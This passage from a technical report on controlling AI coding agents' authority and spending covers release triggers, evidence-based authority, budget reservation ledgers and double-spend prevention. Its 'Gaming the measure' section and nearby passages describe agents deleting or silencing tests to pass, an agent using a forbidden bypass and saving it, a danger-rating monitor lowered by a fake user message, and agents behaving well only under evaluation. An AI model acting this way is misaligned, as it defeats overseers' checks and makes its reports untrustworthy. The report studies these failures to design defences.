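People do use settings outside that range. Zabolotnii took weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from a software vendor's introductory example, and applied them to 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to write a file. The weighted score let through 56 of the 63 writes it should have blocked. An all-must-pass rule using the same warnings blocked all 63. When Zabolotnii chose the weights and threshold in hindsight, the weighted score matched the all-must-pass rule in every case, so the original settings caused the errors.

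All-must-pass rules can reject a lot of good work. If each of ten independent checks passes 95% of good work, only about 60% of it passes all ten. A sensible compromise is to give a veto to the few checks whose failure nothing else can make up for, and to use a score for matters such as documentation and style. A veto can also be conditional. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a phase in which agents wrote files cannot end without a clean security scan. For the second tranche, the tests, the review and the scan should each have a veto.

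### How often the trigger will be wrong

Suppose 10% of the work the agent submits is unfit for use, and the only check is a set of tests that passes 95% of fit work and 10% of unfit work. Out of 1,000 submissions, 900 are fit, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 unfit submissions, 10 pass. The company therefore makes 865 releases, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are wrong.

If the agent learns what the tests look for and 80% of its unfit work passes, the company makes 935 releases, of which 80, about 8.6%, are wrong. With one decision a month, that is roughly one wrong release a year, up from one every eight years. Fit work passes as often as before, so the company would see only a slightly higher pass rate.

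A reviewer with the same original error rates could help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the reviewer catches the work that the tests miss.

| Checks | Wrong releases | Fit work refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1.2% | 5% |
| Tests and reviewer, independent errors | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| Tests and reviewer, identical errors | 1.2% | 5% |
| Gamed tests alone | 8.6% | 5% |
| Gamed tests and reviewer, independent errors | 1.0% | 9.8% |
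| Gamed tests, and a reviewer who misses half of what they miss | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Gamed tests, and a reviewer who goes by the test report | 8.6% | 5% |

Errors are independent when faulty work that passes the tests is no more likely than other faulty work to get past the reviewer. This is hard to achieve because subtle faults are hard for both tests and reviewers to catch. A reviewer who first sees that the tests passed, or a second language model from the same family as the agent, will probably share many of the errors. The company can make the errors more independent by having the reviewer read the code before seeing the test results.

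Adding the second check also causes more good work to be refused. Good work makes up a third of refusals with tests alone and nearly half with two independent checks, so the company needs a quick way to review a refusal.

Repeated attempts weaken any check whose errors are partly random. If unfit work has a 10% chance of passing each time and the agent can submit it three times unchanged, 27% of it gets through, and the share of releases that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 2.9%. *A Deterministic Control Plane* allows three automatic attempts at a fix in each phase and then calls a human. A stricter trigger could rule out retesting a version that has already failed.

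All these results depend on the assumed 10%, and the company should be suspicious of any such figure that it measures on its own examples. Zabolotnii revised his checks to close gaps that the 174 cases revealed, and the revised checks then missed nothing on those cases. He then had a model from another company write 124 new cases, showing it only the policy and a public description of the checks. The checks missed 35 of the 79 faulty writes in the new cases. After he excluded faults that the checks were not meant to catch, they had missed 16 of 62, or 26%. At that rate, tests alone would give about 2.9% wrong releases. The cases were invented, so 26% is not an estimate for real work, but it is far above the zero measured on the original cases. The weighted score with the best settings missed the same 35, because combining checks cannot catch a fault that none of them detects.

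### Authority that follows the evidence

A tranche trigger releases the money after a single check of the evidence. Two proposals from 2026 instead let the agent's authority rise and fall as the evidence changes.

Zabolotnii calls his version a runtime assurance contract. It has six parts: limits on what the agent may do alone, the components allowed to do each task, a policy for choosing the next step, the people who can review, the records to keep, and the mandatory checks. After each output, the policy chooses among steps such as verifying, retrying, asking a human, waiting or acting. If it chooses to act, the action goes ahead only when every applicable check passes. An agent preparing a medication order from an outdated medication list would have to refresh the list and then wait for a qualified clinician. These requirements apply however confident the model is, and an approval lapses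 if the context, rules, component, input or output changes before the action.

Zabolotnii tested the contract on 18 hand-written sequences of events. The full version selected the expected step in all 18. A version that ran the same checks without any memory of earlier steps did so in 12, and one that kept accepting approvals after the context or policy had changed did so in 13. The memory therefore matters, at least in sequences written to need it. In a later trial with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, both the contract and a separately written conventional system with the same features matched all the labels given by two separate sessions of a language model. Zabolotnii accepts that this shows no advantage for his design, and he has not tried it in a deployed system.

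Shajari's proposal, assurance-conditioned authorization, distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions at the time of collection still hold. If the company moves the maintenance agent to a different model, last month's test records are still genuine but no longer applicable, because they describe the old model's work.

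The system first discards evidence that is invalid or inapplicable. It then works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, and a policy converts those claims into limits on amounts, actions and independence. The limits cannot exceed a ceiling the person in charge has set. Each change in the agent's authority increases a counter, so the software can reject an action approved under earlier limits.

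Shajari tested this on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 per order. In normal market conditions, the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market entered conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the evidence was still valid but no longer applied. The agent lost live trading, its limit fell to $1,000, and it could only propose practice orders for a human to approve. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard correctly had no effect.

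In another test, two policies received the same evidence after the same change. One cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, and the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The evidence did not determine the amount, so someone still has to choose and justify it.

Shajari designed the framework, the prototype and the scenarios, and fed each change directly into the system. The tests therefore show that the system responds correctly to changes it is given, but not whether a monitor would detect a real market disruption, or how soon. He also tested only agents losing and regaining authority, not earning more than they started with.

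Continuously recalculating authority is probably more work than a 1,000-dollar monthly budget justifies, but the company can easily use the idea of applicability. It can write the assumptions behind each trigger next to it, such as the model, the codebase and the test server, and require new evidence when one of them changes.

### Gaming the measure

The main objection to measurable triggers is that they change what the agent works towards. Once $450 depends on passing tests, the agent has a reason to pass them whether or not it fixes the code. It could delete a failing test or write a special case that returns the expected answer. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because deleting the test may be the shortest path to the stated goal.

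Zabolotnii cites a reported incident with an open-source system whose agents save their own skills for later use. An agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then stored the method, and the system's later refinements made the bypass work better. His blind cases also indicate how many bypasses are possible. Eight of the 16 missed faults silenced tests across the whole suite, for example through a setting that stops the test program from running them.

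*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts part of the objection. It proposes that an agent gain authority through evidence, up to a ceiling that only the user can raise. But it describes the evidence requirement as a way to make the agent more reliable, and warns that the requirement fails as a security control whenever the agent can manufacture the evidence.

The most direct solution is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), a language model writes proofs that code is correct, and a separate program verifies them. The surrounding software also compares the result with a snapshot from the start of the task, and rejects the work if the model has altered the specification or a protected file. It also rejects commands that could recover the original source from the project's history. The maintenance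 company could likewise run its tests from a copy it saved on the first of the month. A maintenance agent sometimes has good reason to change a test, so changes to tests should go to the reviewer separately.

Hidden tests help too, because the agent cannot write special cases for tests it hasn't seen. However, they become less effective with each refusal, which reveals something about them. This is another reason to limit the number of attempts and to tell the agent only that it failed, although an honest agent will then find it harder to correct its mistake.

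Replacing the measures with judgement would still leave the triggers open to gaming, because judgement can be swayed by persuasion. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model rated the danger of each action out of 10 and paused anything rated 3 or more for a human to decide. When its developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below the threshold. A vague trigger would also leave the company arguing about what "good work" meant with 450 dollars at stake and a deadline approaching.

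The company can also limit how much a false pass is worth. If the agent games the tests as in the example, an unfit submission gets through in 8% of months. If each one wastes the whole tranche, the average loss is 36 dollars a month. An independent reviewer cuts this to 3.60 dollars, so a review that costs more than about 32 dollars would cost more than it saves on the tranche. The stronger reason to pay for a review is that bad code can do damage once customers are using it.

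None of these replies covers an agent that behaves well only when it can tell that someone is evaluating it. Shajari acknowledges that genuine, current and applicable evidence could overstate how well such an agent will behave in real operation, and his framework does not model this. The problem is limited for the second tranche, because the tests and the reviewer examine the same code that the company will use. The problem is more serious for production access if its trigger relies on the agent's conduct in a test environment. A month of good behaviour there is weak evidence of what the agent will do with a live customer database, so the company should also check each change before it reaches production.

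## Enforcing the limit before the spend

Once a trigger has released a tranche, the enforcement point has to refuse any spending the tranche doesn't cover. It has to sit outside the model because a model can be told its limit and still exceed it. Anthropic describes its task budgets as advisory. They give Claude a running countdown of its tokens, but the software running the agent doesn't receive that countdown and would have to keep its own count to know when to stop the agent. Anthropic also offers a hard limit, but it applies to each request separately, so an agent can stay under it on every request and still spend the month's budget.

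The enforcement point also has to cover every way the agent can spend money. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) puts the check at the operation that accesses the resource, arguing that a check in the wrapper around a tool is not enough. If the maintenance agent can read the company's API key, which works like a password for a paid model service, it can write a script that calls the service directly, and the ledger will not record those calls. The enforcement point should therefore hold the key and make the paid calls for the agent.

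### Reserve, run and settle

Suppose the agent has 5 dollars left and is about to make a model call with 100,000 tokens of input and at most 20,000 tokens of output. At invented prices of 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, the input costs 30 cents and the output costs at most 30 cents.

The enforcement point first reserves 60 cents, the most the call could cost. If the free balance were smaller than that, the enforcement point would reject the call, and no request would leave the company. It then sends the request with the output cap attached. The model writes only 4,000 tokens, so the actual charge is 36 cents. To settle, the enforcement point records that charge and returns the other 24 cents to the free balance.

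| Step | Free | Reserved | Spent on this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $5.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Reserve and run | $4.40 | $0.60 | $0.00 |
| Settle | $4.64 | $0.00 | $0.36 |

In general, the reservation for a call is

r = p_in · n + p_out · m

where n is a safe estimate of the input tokens, m is the output cap, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. The enforcement point makes the reservation only if r, the money already spent and the money already reserved add up to no more than the budget. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, total spending cannot exceed the budget.

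In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) says this works only if the estimate never falls below the input tokens the provider bills, the provider respects the output cap and reports usage truthfully, and prices don't change during the session. In his proof, he also claims that the reservations add up to no more than the budget, which is true only without refunds. For example, a one-dollar budget can cover two 60-cent reservations in turn if the first call costs 20 cents and the other 40 cents are refunded. Spending still stays within the limit because refunds return only unspent money.

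When a call fails, Khan's software counts the whole reservation as spent. This may include money the provider never charged, but it keeps the ledger from overstating the remaining budget.

### When a single call exceeds the budget

Many commercial controls add up the cost after each call and then allow or block the next one. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates such a cap on agents that Anthropic hosts, using a market-research session with a limit of 10 cents. The platform checks the total between model requests, so the request that crossed the limit finished, and the session paused at 12 cents.

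The overshoot can be as large as one whole call, or one call per agent when several run at once. The last call tends to be large because the resent conversation keeps growing. Khan cites a report of a single call that used up to 2 million tokens. At 3 dollars per million tokens, a call that size would cost 6 dollars, more than the maintenance agent has left.

Khan compared his software with five common setups on a task in which the agent kept retrying. With a limit of 2 cents, all five exceeded it in 30 of 30 runs, and his never did. In another test, with a limit of about half a cent, controls that checked the cost after each call went over by 5 to 68%, depending on the model provider. Controls that counted steps instead of money did far worse, and one spent almost 14 times the limit.

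These percentages are large mainly because the limits were so small. An overrun of a third of a cent wouldn't matter in a 400-dollar tranche. Khan's software also stayed within the half-cent limit on one of Anthropic's models by refusing the first call, so it spent nothing and did no work.

### Output caps and hidden reasoning

The enforcement point cannot calculate a call's maximum cost without an output cap. The cap is harder to set for models that reason before answering, because the customer never sees much of their output. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, these hidden tokens still take up space in the model's context and count toward the bill.

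Khan argues that hidden reasoning breaks his guarantee, because providers charge for reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't limit. But OpenAI says its current setting, max_output_tokens, limits the tokens a model generates, which would include the hidden ones. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, Atty explained in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that the old setting had meant both the tokens generated and the tokens returned. Those numbers now differed, so OpenAI required a new setting. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* likewise requires the reasoning allowance to be smaller than the output cap.

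If the providers' descriptions are accurate, a reservation for the full output cap still covers the reasoning. The guarantee fails if the reservation is instead based on the length of past answers, because Khan puts hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output. At the invented price, a 1,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents by itself and 31.5 cents with 20 times as much reasoning. A lower cap would make the reservation smaller, but the model might then use all of it on reasoning and return no answer, as happened in Verma's experiment.

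The ledger also depends on the usage the provider reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true amount, and spending exceeded the budget in 666 of 1,000 sessions. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the ledger against the true cost every three calls reduced that average to about 23%. Real billing figures often arrive hours later, so a company would more likely check the ledger against them once a day and keep some money in reserve to cover any difference.

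### A catalogue of overruns

Khan also collected public reports of agents that had overspent. He searched the fault reports of 21 agent-software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a report about excessive costs. He kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, dating from 2023 to April 2026.

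He counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. Another 28 are gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline. The most expensive incident cost one user about 2,150 dollars.

Khan sorts all 110 reports into eight groups by cause. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 reports, followed by costs that users could not see properly, with 22. Growing context and growing storage account for 13 each, missing or broken budget features for 12, and delegation to several agents for 11. Settings that the software silently ignored and the cost of images and other media account for 6 each.

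A second person labelled the reports independently. Khan measures the agreement between the two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for four basic labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request) but only 0.44 for the eight causes, so the number of reports assigned to each cause is approximate.

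The number 63 is less certain than the first kappa (0.837) suggests, because that kappa does not measure the separate grouping Khan used to arrive at 63. The catalogue labels 82 of the 110 reports as bugs.

The catalogue also cannot show how often agents overspend, and Khan does not claim that it does. He chose projects partly because they had reported cost problems, and he has no count of the agents that ran without such problems. He also checked 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12 of them. But only one person labelled those reports, and a single report from a project with thousands of users is little evidence of the risk to each user. The catalogue is more useful as a list of failures to test a budget against.

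### Four sub-agents and five dollars

Delegation can cause overspending even when every agent checks the balance first. Suppose 5 dollars remain and the maintenance agent has four sub-agents, each with a job that costs 3 dollars. All four read the balance at the same moment, find 5 dollars and start work. Together they spend 12 dollars, 7 more than the company had left. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on whose steps happen first.

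To prevent this, the enforcement point must check the balance and subtract the reservation in one uninterruptible step, called an atomic operation. The first sub-agent then reserves 3 dollars, which leaves 2, and the enforcement point rejects the other three requests. If the first job costs only 2 dollars, settlement raises the free balance to 3 dollars and another sub-agent can start. The ledger should be locked only during the check and subtraction. Locking it for the whole job would make the sub-agents work one at a time even when there was enough money for all of them.

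The company could instead divide the money in advance, giving each sub-agent $1.25. That also prevents the race, but no sub-agent could then afford a $3 job.

Khan tested both solutions with three sub-agents running at once. In most of the tests, each sub-agent had 31 thousandths of a cent reserved and spent 23.

| Design | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to run | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
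| Shared Python counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget divided in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unsafe counter failed every time, while the three disciplined designs never failed. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. The runs demonstrate how the race happens, but not how often it would happen in real use. The unsafe counter would also have stayed within a budget of 69 or more.

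The divided budget is Khan's own contribution. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data, including each budget. Spending from a budget replaces it with a new one holding the remainder, and splitting it replaces it with two smaller ones. The compiler rejects any program that tries to copy a budget, spend the same one twice or use one after giving it away. Khan wrote nine small programs that broke these rules, and the compiler rejected them all.

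The program still enforces the dollar limit by ordinary subtraction as it runs, not through the compiler. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did as well, with no overshoot in 30 runs. Ye and Tan's contract framework also matched Khan's software in a direct comparison. The advantage of Khan's design is that a programmer cannot forget the lock and still get a working program.

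That advantage is limited to one program written in Rust, and none of the 21 projects in his catalogue uses Rust. Any code with permission to create a budget can also create a second one. For most companies, a shared ledger with atomic reservations is more practical.

### The price of caution

In the test with the locked counter, two sub-agents could have run for a total of 46 units, within the budget of 60. The counter allowed only one because cautious estimates reserve more than the calls will use, and two reservations came to 62.

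Khan's default estimator measures the length of the request in bytes, because text rarely has more tokens than bytes, and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. It then adds the cost of the full output cap. Its median reservation is 2.51 times the actual cost, compared with 2.11 times for an adaptive version, so the adaptive version is only slightly better for a typical call. Khan's reported range of four to six times for the default makes the gap look larger, because the top of that range is an average, which a few very large reservations pull up.

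A third method counts the input tokens directly before each call. It reserves about 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds of delay.

The table applies these figures to calls that actually cost 50 cents, when the maintenance agent has 5 dollars left.

| Estimator | Reserved per call | Calls that can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Default, average (6.2 times) | $3.10 | 1 |
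| Default, median (2.51 times) | $1.26 | 3 |
| Adaptive, median (2.11 times) | $1.06 | 4 |
| Direct counting (1.1 times) | $0.55 | 9 |

Direct counting may do worse than this in practice. The output can't be counted until the model writes it, so the reservation still has to cover the full output cap. If most answers are much shorter than the cap, lowering the cap may help more than a better estimator. In the earlier example, lowering the cap from 20,000 to 5,000 tokens would cut the reservation from 60 cents to 37.5 cents.

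When calls run one after another, over-reservation matters mainly near the end of the budget. Khan added his software to an existing Rust agent framework and gave it 40 small tasks with a limit of 5 cents. It completed 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The average call cost about 0.18 cents but reserved about 1.04 cents, so the agent had to stop with almost a cent unspent. That was about a fifth of the budget, but one unused reservation is a tiny part of a 400-dollar tranche.

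### Which commercial budgets stop an agent

Vendors use "budget" both for controls that stop an agent and for controls that only send an email. The differences are clear from Databricks' *Set budgets and spend limits for Unity Gateway*, Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* and GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, which covers the coding assistant Copilot.

| Control | What happens at the limit | When it acts |
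|---|---|---|
| Anthropic task budget | Nothing outside the model stops the agent | Never |
| Anthropic session budget | The session pauses | Between model requests |
| GitHub budget for one user | GitHub always blocks the user | At the next request |
| GitHub budget for a cost centre, organization or enterprise | GitHub blocks further use only if the customer has turned on a setting | At the next request |
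| Databricks budget | Databricks sends an email or blocks new requests, as the customer chooses | Within moments, using estimated costs |
| Snowflake budget | Snowflake runs a procedure, which can remove access if the customer has set that up | Up to eight hours later, or two with a faster option |

GitHub (2026) introduced usage-based billing for all Copilot plans on 1 June, along with new budgets for individual users. For its larger budgets, the setting that stops spending at the limit is off by default, so a company could set a 1,000-dollar limit and still be charged for usage above it. GitHub advises customers to turn the setting on when they create a budget.

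Even a budget that blocks spending may act too late. The looping agents in the case Ye and Tan describe cost an average of about 178 dollars an hour. At that rate, a two-hour delay would cost about 356 dollars, and an eight-hour delay would cost over 1,400 dollars, more than the maintenance agent's entire monthly grant. Snowflake warns customers about the delay and suggests an alert at 80% of the budget.

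Databricks reacts much faster, but it lets active requests finish and tells customers not to rely on its budgets as an absolute limit on the bill. It also offers daily limits for each user. The maintenance company could set a daily limit of perhaps 40 dollars, so that a fault on the first night would not use up the whole first tranche.

The session budget that Avilla demonstrates is the closest of these to a hard stop. It covers sub-agents and keeps the agent's files when it pauses, so the work can continue if somebody raises the limit. However, it counts only the cost of model tokens, not rented machines, and the customer has to set it when the session begins. It also applies to only one session, so twenty sessions with a 60-dollar limit each could spend 1,200 dollars in total.

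Docker's agent software has a similar limit for each session, and delegated work counts toward it. The software keeps the count in memory, so restarting the server resets it to zero even if the old conversation continues. The maintenance company therefore needs its own ledger for the monthly grant, with a reservation for every paid call. It can still use a vendor's 60-dollar limit on each session, which would contain a runaway task if the ledger failed.

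## Keeping one budget from being spent twice

The company's ledger settles each reservation when the outcome of the call arrives. Sometimes it never arrives, because the network drops a reply, a machine crashes halfway through a payment, or a sub-agent stops responding. The ledger then has to count the reserved money as either spent or free. If it wrongly counts the money as free, the company can pay twice even though no agent exceeded its share.

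### One approval, two transfers

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who approves one transfer of 500 dollars. The payment system issues the agent a single-use token (a digital pass, not a unit of text). The agent presents the token and the transfer succeeds, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent can't distinguish this from a failed transfer, so it requests the transfer again. The system checks that the user approved the payment and issues a new token, and another 500 dollars leaves the account.

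Neither token was used twice, so a check for reused tokens finds nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues call it semantic replay when a system acts on one approval more times than the user allowed, using a new identifier each time.

Conventional software often handles lost replies with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the receiving service returns the first result instead of repeating the action. This works well when the retry is an exact copy of the original request. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools, so the second attempt no longer shares an identifier with the first.

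Xu and colleagues measured how often agents propose an equivalent action again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertainty, running each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart.

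Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat ordinary actions. A repeat isn't necessarily bad judgement either, because trying again would be right if the transfer had failed. A more capable model might check the account first, but the payment system still has to make a retry safe.

Tracking only token identifiers stopped none of the 4,036 repeats. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues tried three published tools for checking agent permissions (Progent, PACT and AIRGuard), and all three allowed every repeat made under a fresh approval token. Their designers built them to judge whether an action is allowed, not to count how often it happens, so this is more a gap in coverage than a defect.

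### Counting approvals instead of tokens

CapLease, the system Xu and colleagues propose, attaches the limit to the user's approval. It identifies an authorization by three things:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action, made up of the user, the operation, its full arguments and the resource it affects. The second part, e, identifies the occasion on which the user confirmed the action, and b is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the transfer.

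The identity doesn't include which agent carries out the action or in which session, so a restarted agent or a sub-agent can't get a second authorization just because it is new. A user who wants to send 500 dollars twice can confirm twice, which produces two values of e. The confirmation screen has to distinguish a second decision from a reload of the first. If it assigns a new identifier to the same decision when it reloads, a single approval will count as two.

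The ledger allows only one record for each pair of σ and e, and each permitted use passes through three states.

| State | When it begins | What a repeated request leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The ledger records the approval | The existing record, with no extra uses |
| Prepared | An agent claims the use, just before the transfer | The same attempt, continued with the same key |
| Committed | The ledger has checked the receipt | Nothing, because no use is left |

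Claiming a use is atomic, as is making a reservation, so only one of several competing agents can succeed. When a use is claimed, the ledger calculates an idempotency key from the record's identifier, the number of the use and the name of the tool. A crash changes none of these, so every later attempt carries the same key.

In the example, the lost confirmation leaves the transfer in the prepared state. The recovery software sends it again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the original receipt, so only 500 dollars leaves the account, and the ledger marks the use as committed. The user can withdraw the approval while the use is still in the issued state, but not once an agent has claimed it, because the money may already have been sent.

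CapLease aims to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ uses issued ≤ b

The rule of one record per approval limits uses issued, which are the uses the ledger makes available. The atomic claim limits admissions, which are the claims the ledger accepts. The limit on effects, which are the transfers that happen, also depends on the bank. If the bank ignores idempotency keys and the recovery software resends an admitted transfer, the transfer can happen twice, and the ledger can't prevent it.

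The test results were consistent with this analysis. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 trials in which they killed the software at one of twelve points and restarted it. When the receiving service recognised repeated keys, no trial produced an extra admission or a duplicate effect. When they substituted a service that did not recognise them, duplicates appeared.

CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document listing the terms of the authorization. Server Ledger, a version the researchers also built, keeps the terms on the server and gives out only a reference to them. Both blocked the same repeats, as expected, because they store the same records and apply the same rules. The signed document therefore adds no protection against double spending, and the maintenance company can add the three states to its existing ledger. The delay would hardly matter, since the full sequence averaged 0.92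 milliseconds in the prototype.

Deciding whether two differently written calls are the same action is harder. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%, without treating any pair with different effects as the same. Someone has to write those rules for every tool that can spend money and update them when the tool changes.

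Most of the maintenance agent's spending has no separate confirmation, because the 400-dollar tranche covers many purchases. If the agent buys the same 60-dollar testing service twice, the ledger accepts both purchases as long as the total stays below 400 dollars. For anything large or hard to reverse, the company could require a separate authorization with b set to 1.

### Three payments from a budget for two

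Delegation creates more ways to spend a budget twice. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and hands the job to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The rule that shares may not add up to more than the whole budget would have prevented this.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a budget can fail even when the shares add up correctly. Suppose a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and lets each of two sub-agents, A and B, make one.

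| Step | A's balance | B's balance | Coordinator's balance | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator divides the budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a payment, but no reply arrives | 0 (1 reserved) | 0 | 0 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| The coordinator assumes A has failed and takes the unit back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| B receives the unit and spends it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, perhaps 3 |
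| A's delayed payment completes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The mistake is the refund in the fourth step. When the coordinator's timer runs out, the payment may have failed or the reply may only be late, and the coordinator has no way to distinguish the two. The refund is safe only if the payment failed. A longer timeout would make the mistake rarer but couldn't rule it out, because a message can always take longer than the timeout.

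Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget. Their ledger divides the money into six parts, which must always add up to the amount issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

For the maintenance agent's first tranche, the ledger might look like this in the middle of the month:

| Part | What it contains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
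| Available | Money free to spend | $150 |
| In transit | Money moving from one agent's ledger to another's | $50 |
| Reserved | Money set aside for actions not yet sent | $20 |
| Quarantined | Money for actions that may have happened | $30 |
| Committed | Money spent | $145 |
| Forfeited | Money given up because nobody could establish the outcome | $5 |
| Total | | $400 |

The equation alone doesn't prevent the third payment. In the failed example, two units are issued and two are recorded as spent, so the ledger balances throughout even though the third payment has no entry. Zhu and Wang add a second rule that each real payment must correspond to exactly one ledger entry, which must cover its cost.

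For this second rule to work, the ledger has to move the money from reserved to quarantined before the request goes out. If the software crashes between the two steps, 30 dollars may sit in quarantine for a payment that nobody sent. If the request went out first, a crash could leave the ledger showing a real payment as unsent, and a clean-up program might then release the money.

A genuine receipt lets the ledger commit the actual charge and return the rest. Returning the full amount requires proof that the payment did not happen and never will. A bank's report that it has no such payment isn't enough, because the request could still be on its way. Zhu and Wang solve this by giving each share of the budget a version number. Raising the number at the enforcement point, which they call fencing, makes the enforcement point reject any new request sent under the old number. If the enforcement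 point then confirms that it never accepted the original request, the money can be reused safely. If it accepted the request before the fence, the payment may still complete, so the money stays in quarantine.

If no proof is available, the company can forfeit the money. The ledger never makes forfeited money available again, even if a late receipt shows the payment was smaller than expected.

Moving money between two ledgers raises a similar problem, because a lost message can leave the same money counted in both. Money in transit belongs to neither ledger until a single shared record changes from pending to accepted or cancelled. That record can change only once, so the sender can't take back money that the recipient has accepted.

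Zhu and Wang proved these properties and tested them on a small scale. A program explored all 16,592 possible states of a model with two units and two agents and found no violation. When they restored the timeout refund, the program found an unsafe refund within a few steps. They then ran ten cases with real databases, killing processes nine times, and an independent checker found no violations. The prototype did not include transfers between ledgers or a real payment provider, so only the proof, with its assumptions, covers those parts.

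### Two routes to one sub-agent

Several agents often send work to the same agent, so the flow of work isn't a simple tree. Suppose the maintenance agent sets aside 50 dollars for a security check and mentions the money in its instructions to two sub-agents. Both ask the same security specialist for help, and each says that 50 dollars is available. If the specialist adds the two amounts, it will plan to spend 100 dollars.

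To prevent this, Zhu and Wang separate who works for whom from who owns which money. Receiving a task from two agents does not in itself give the specialist any money. It can combine two amounts only if they come from different parts of the original budget, both are still current, and the ledger removes them from their old owners in the same step. Two sub-agents that each owned a separate 25 dollars could therefore fund a 50-dollar check, but two references to the same 50 dollars could not fund a 100-dollar one.

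A balance alone doesn't show where the budget came from, so the ledger has to record the source of each amount to prevent double spending. When Zhu and Wang removed the checks for overlapping and outdated claims from one of their models, four units of budget became eight spendable units.

### When the network splits

Suppose the company runs agents in two data centres, and the connection between them fails while 50 dollars of the budget is not assigned to either. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can let either side keep spending that money and also guarantee that only one side spends it.

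If only the first data centre receives a request for the 50 dollars, by assumption it must approve the request using only its own records. The same is true of the second data centre if only it receives a request. If both receive one, neither can tell that the other has also received one, so both approve and the company spends 100 dollars.

The company can avoid this by dividing the money before the connection fails. If one data centre gets 30 dollars and the other gets 20, each can spend its share independently without the two exceeding the total. But if the first needs 35 dollars, it has to wait, even if the second isn't using its 20. The company can instead keep one ledger for both sites, but then any site that loses contact with the ledger must stop spending.

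A single ledger is probably better for a 1,000-dollar monthly budget. Waiting an hour to fix a bug does little harm, and the company doesn't have to build and test transfers between ledgers. Dividing the money makes more sense for agents that must keep working during an outage, such as those that respond to security incidents.

### What the guarantees assume

As with any spending limit, every action that spends money has to pass through the enforcement point. Browsers are easy to overlook, because an agent may be able to press a "buy" button on a website even if the company has blocked the corresponding tool call.

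The receiving service must also recognise repeated requests, and Zhu and Wang want there to be a way to look up what happened to a particular request. They distinguish three levels of support. If the service recognises repeats, answers such queries and can refuse outdated requests, both the ledger and the real payments stay within the budget. If the service only issues receipts, the company can stay safe by never refunding an uncertain payment, but some of the money may remain locked permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger may balance and still be wrong about what the company spent. The company should find out how long a service keeps its keys, because a retry after that time would count as a new request.

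As before, suppliers must not be able to charge more than the reserved amount. Both designs also depend on the ledger keeping its history. Restoring yesterday's backup after a disk failure would erase the record of today's payments, and the ledger would show that money as available again. The company would need to compare a restored ledger with the suppliers' records before letting agents spend from it.

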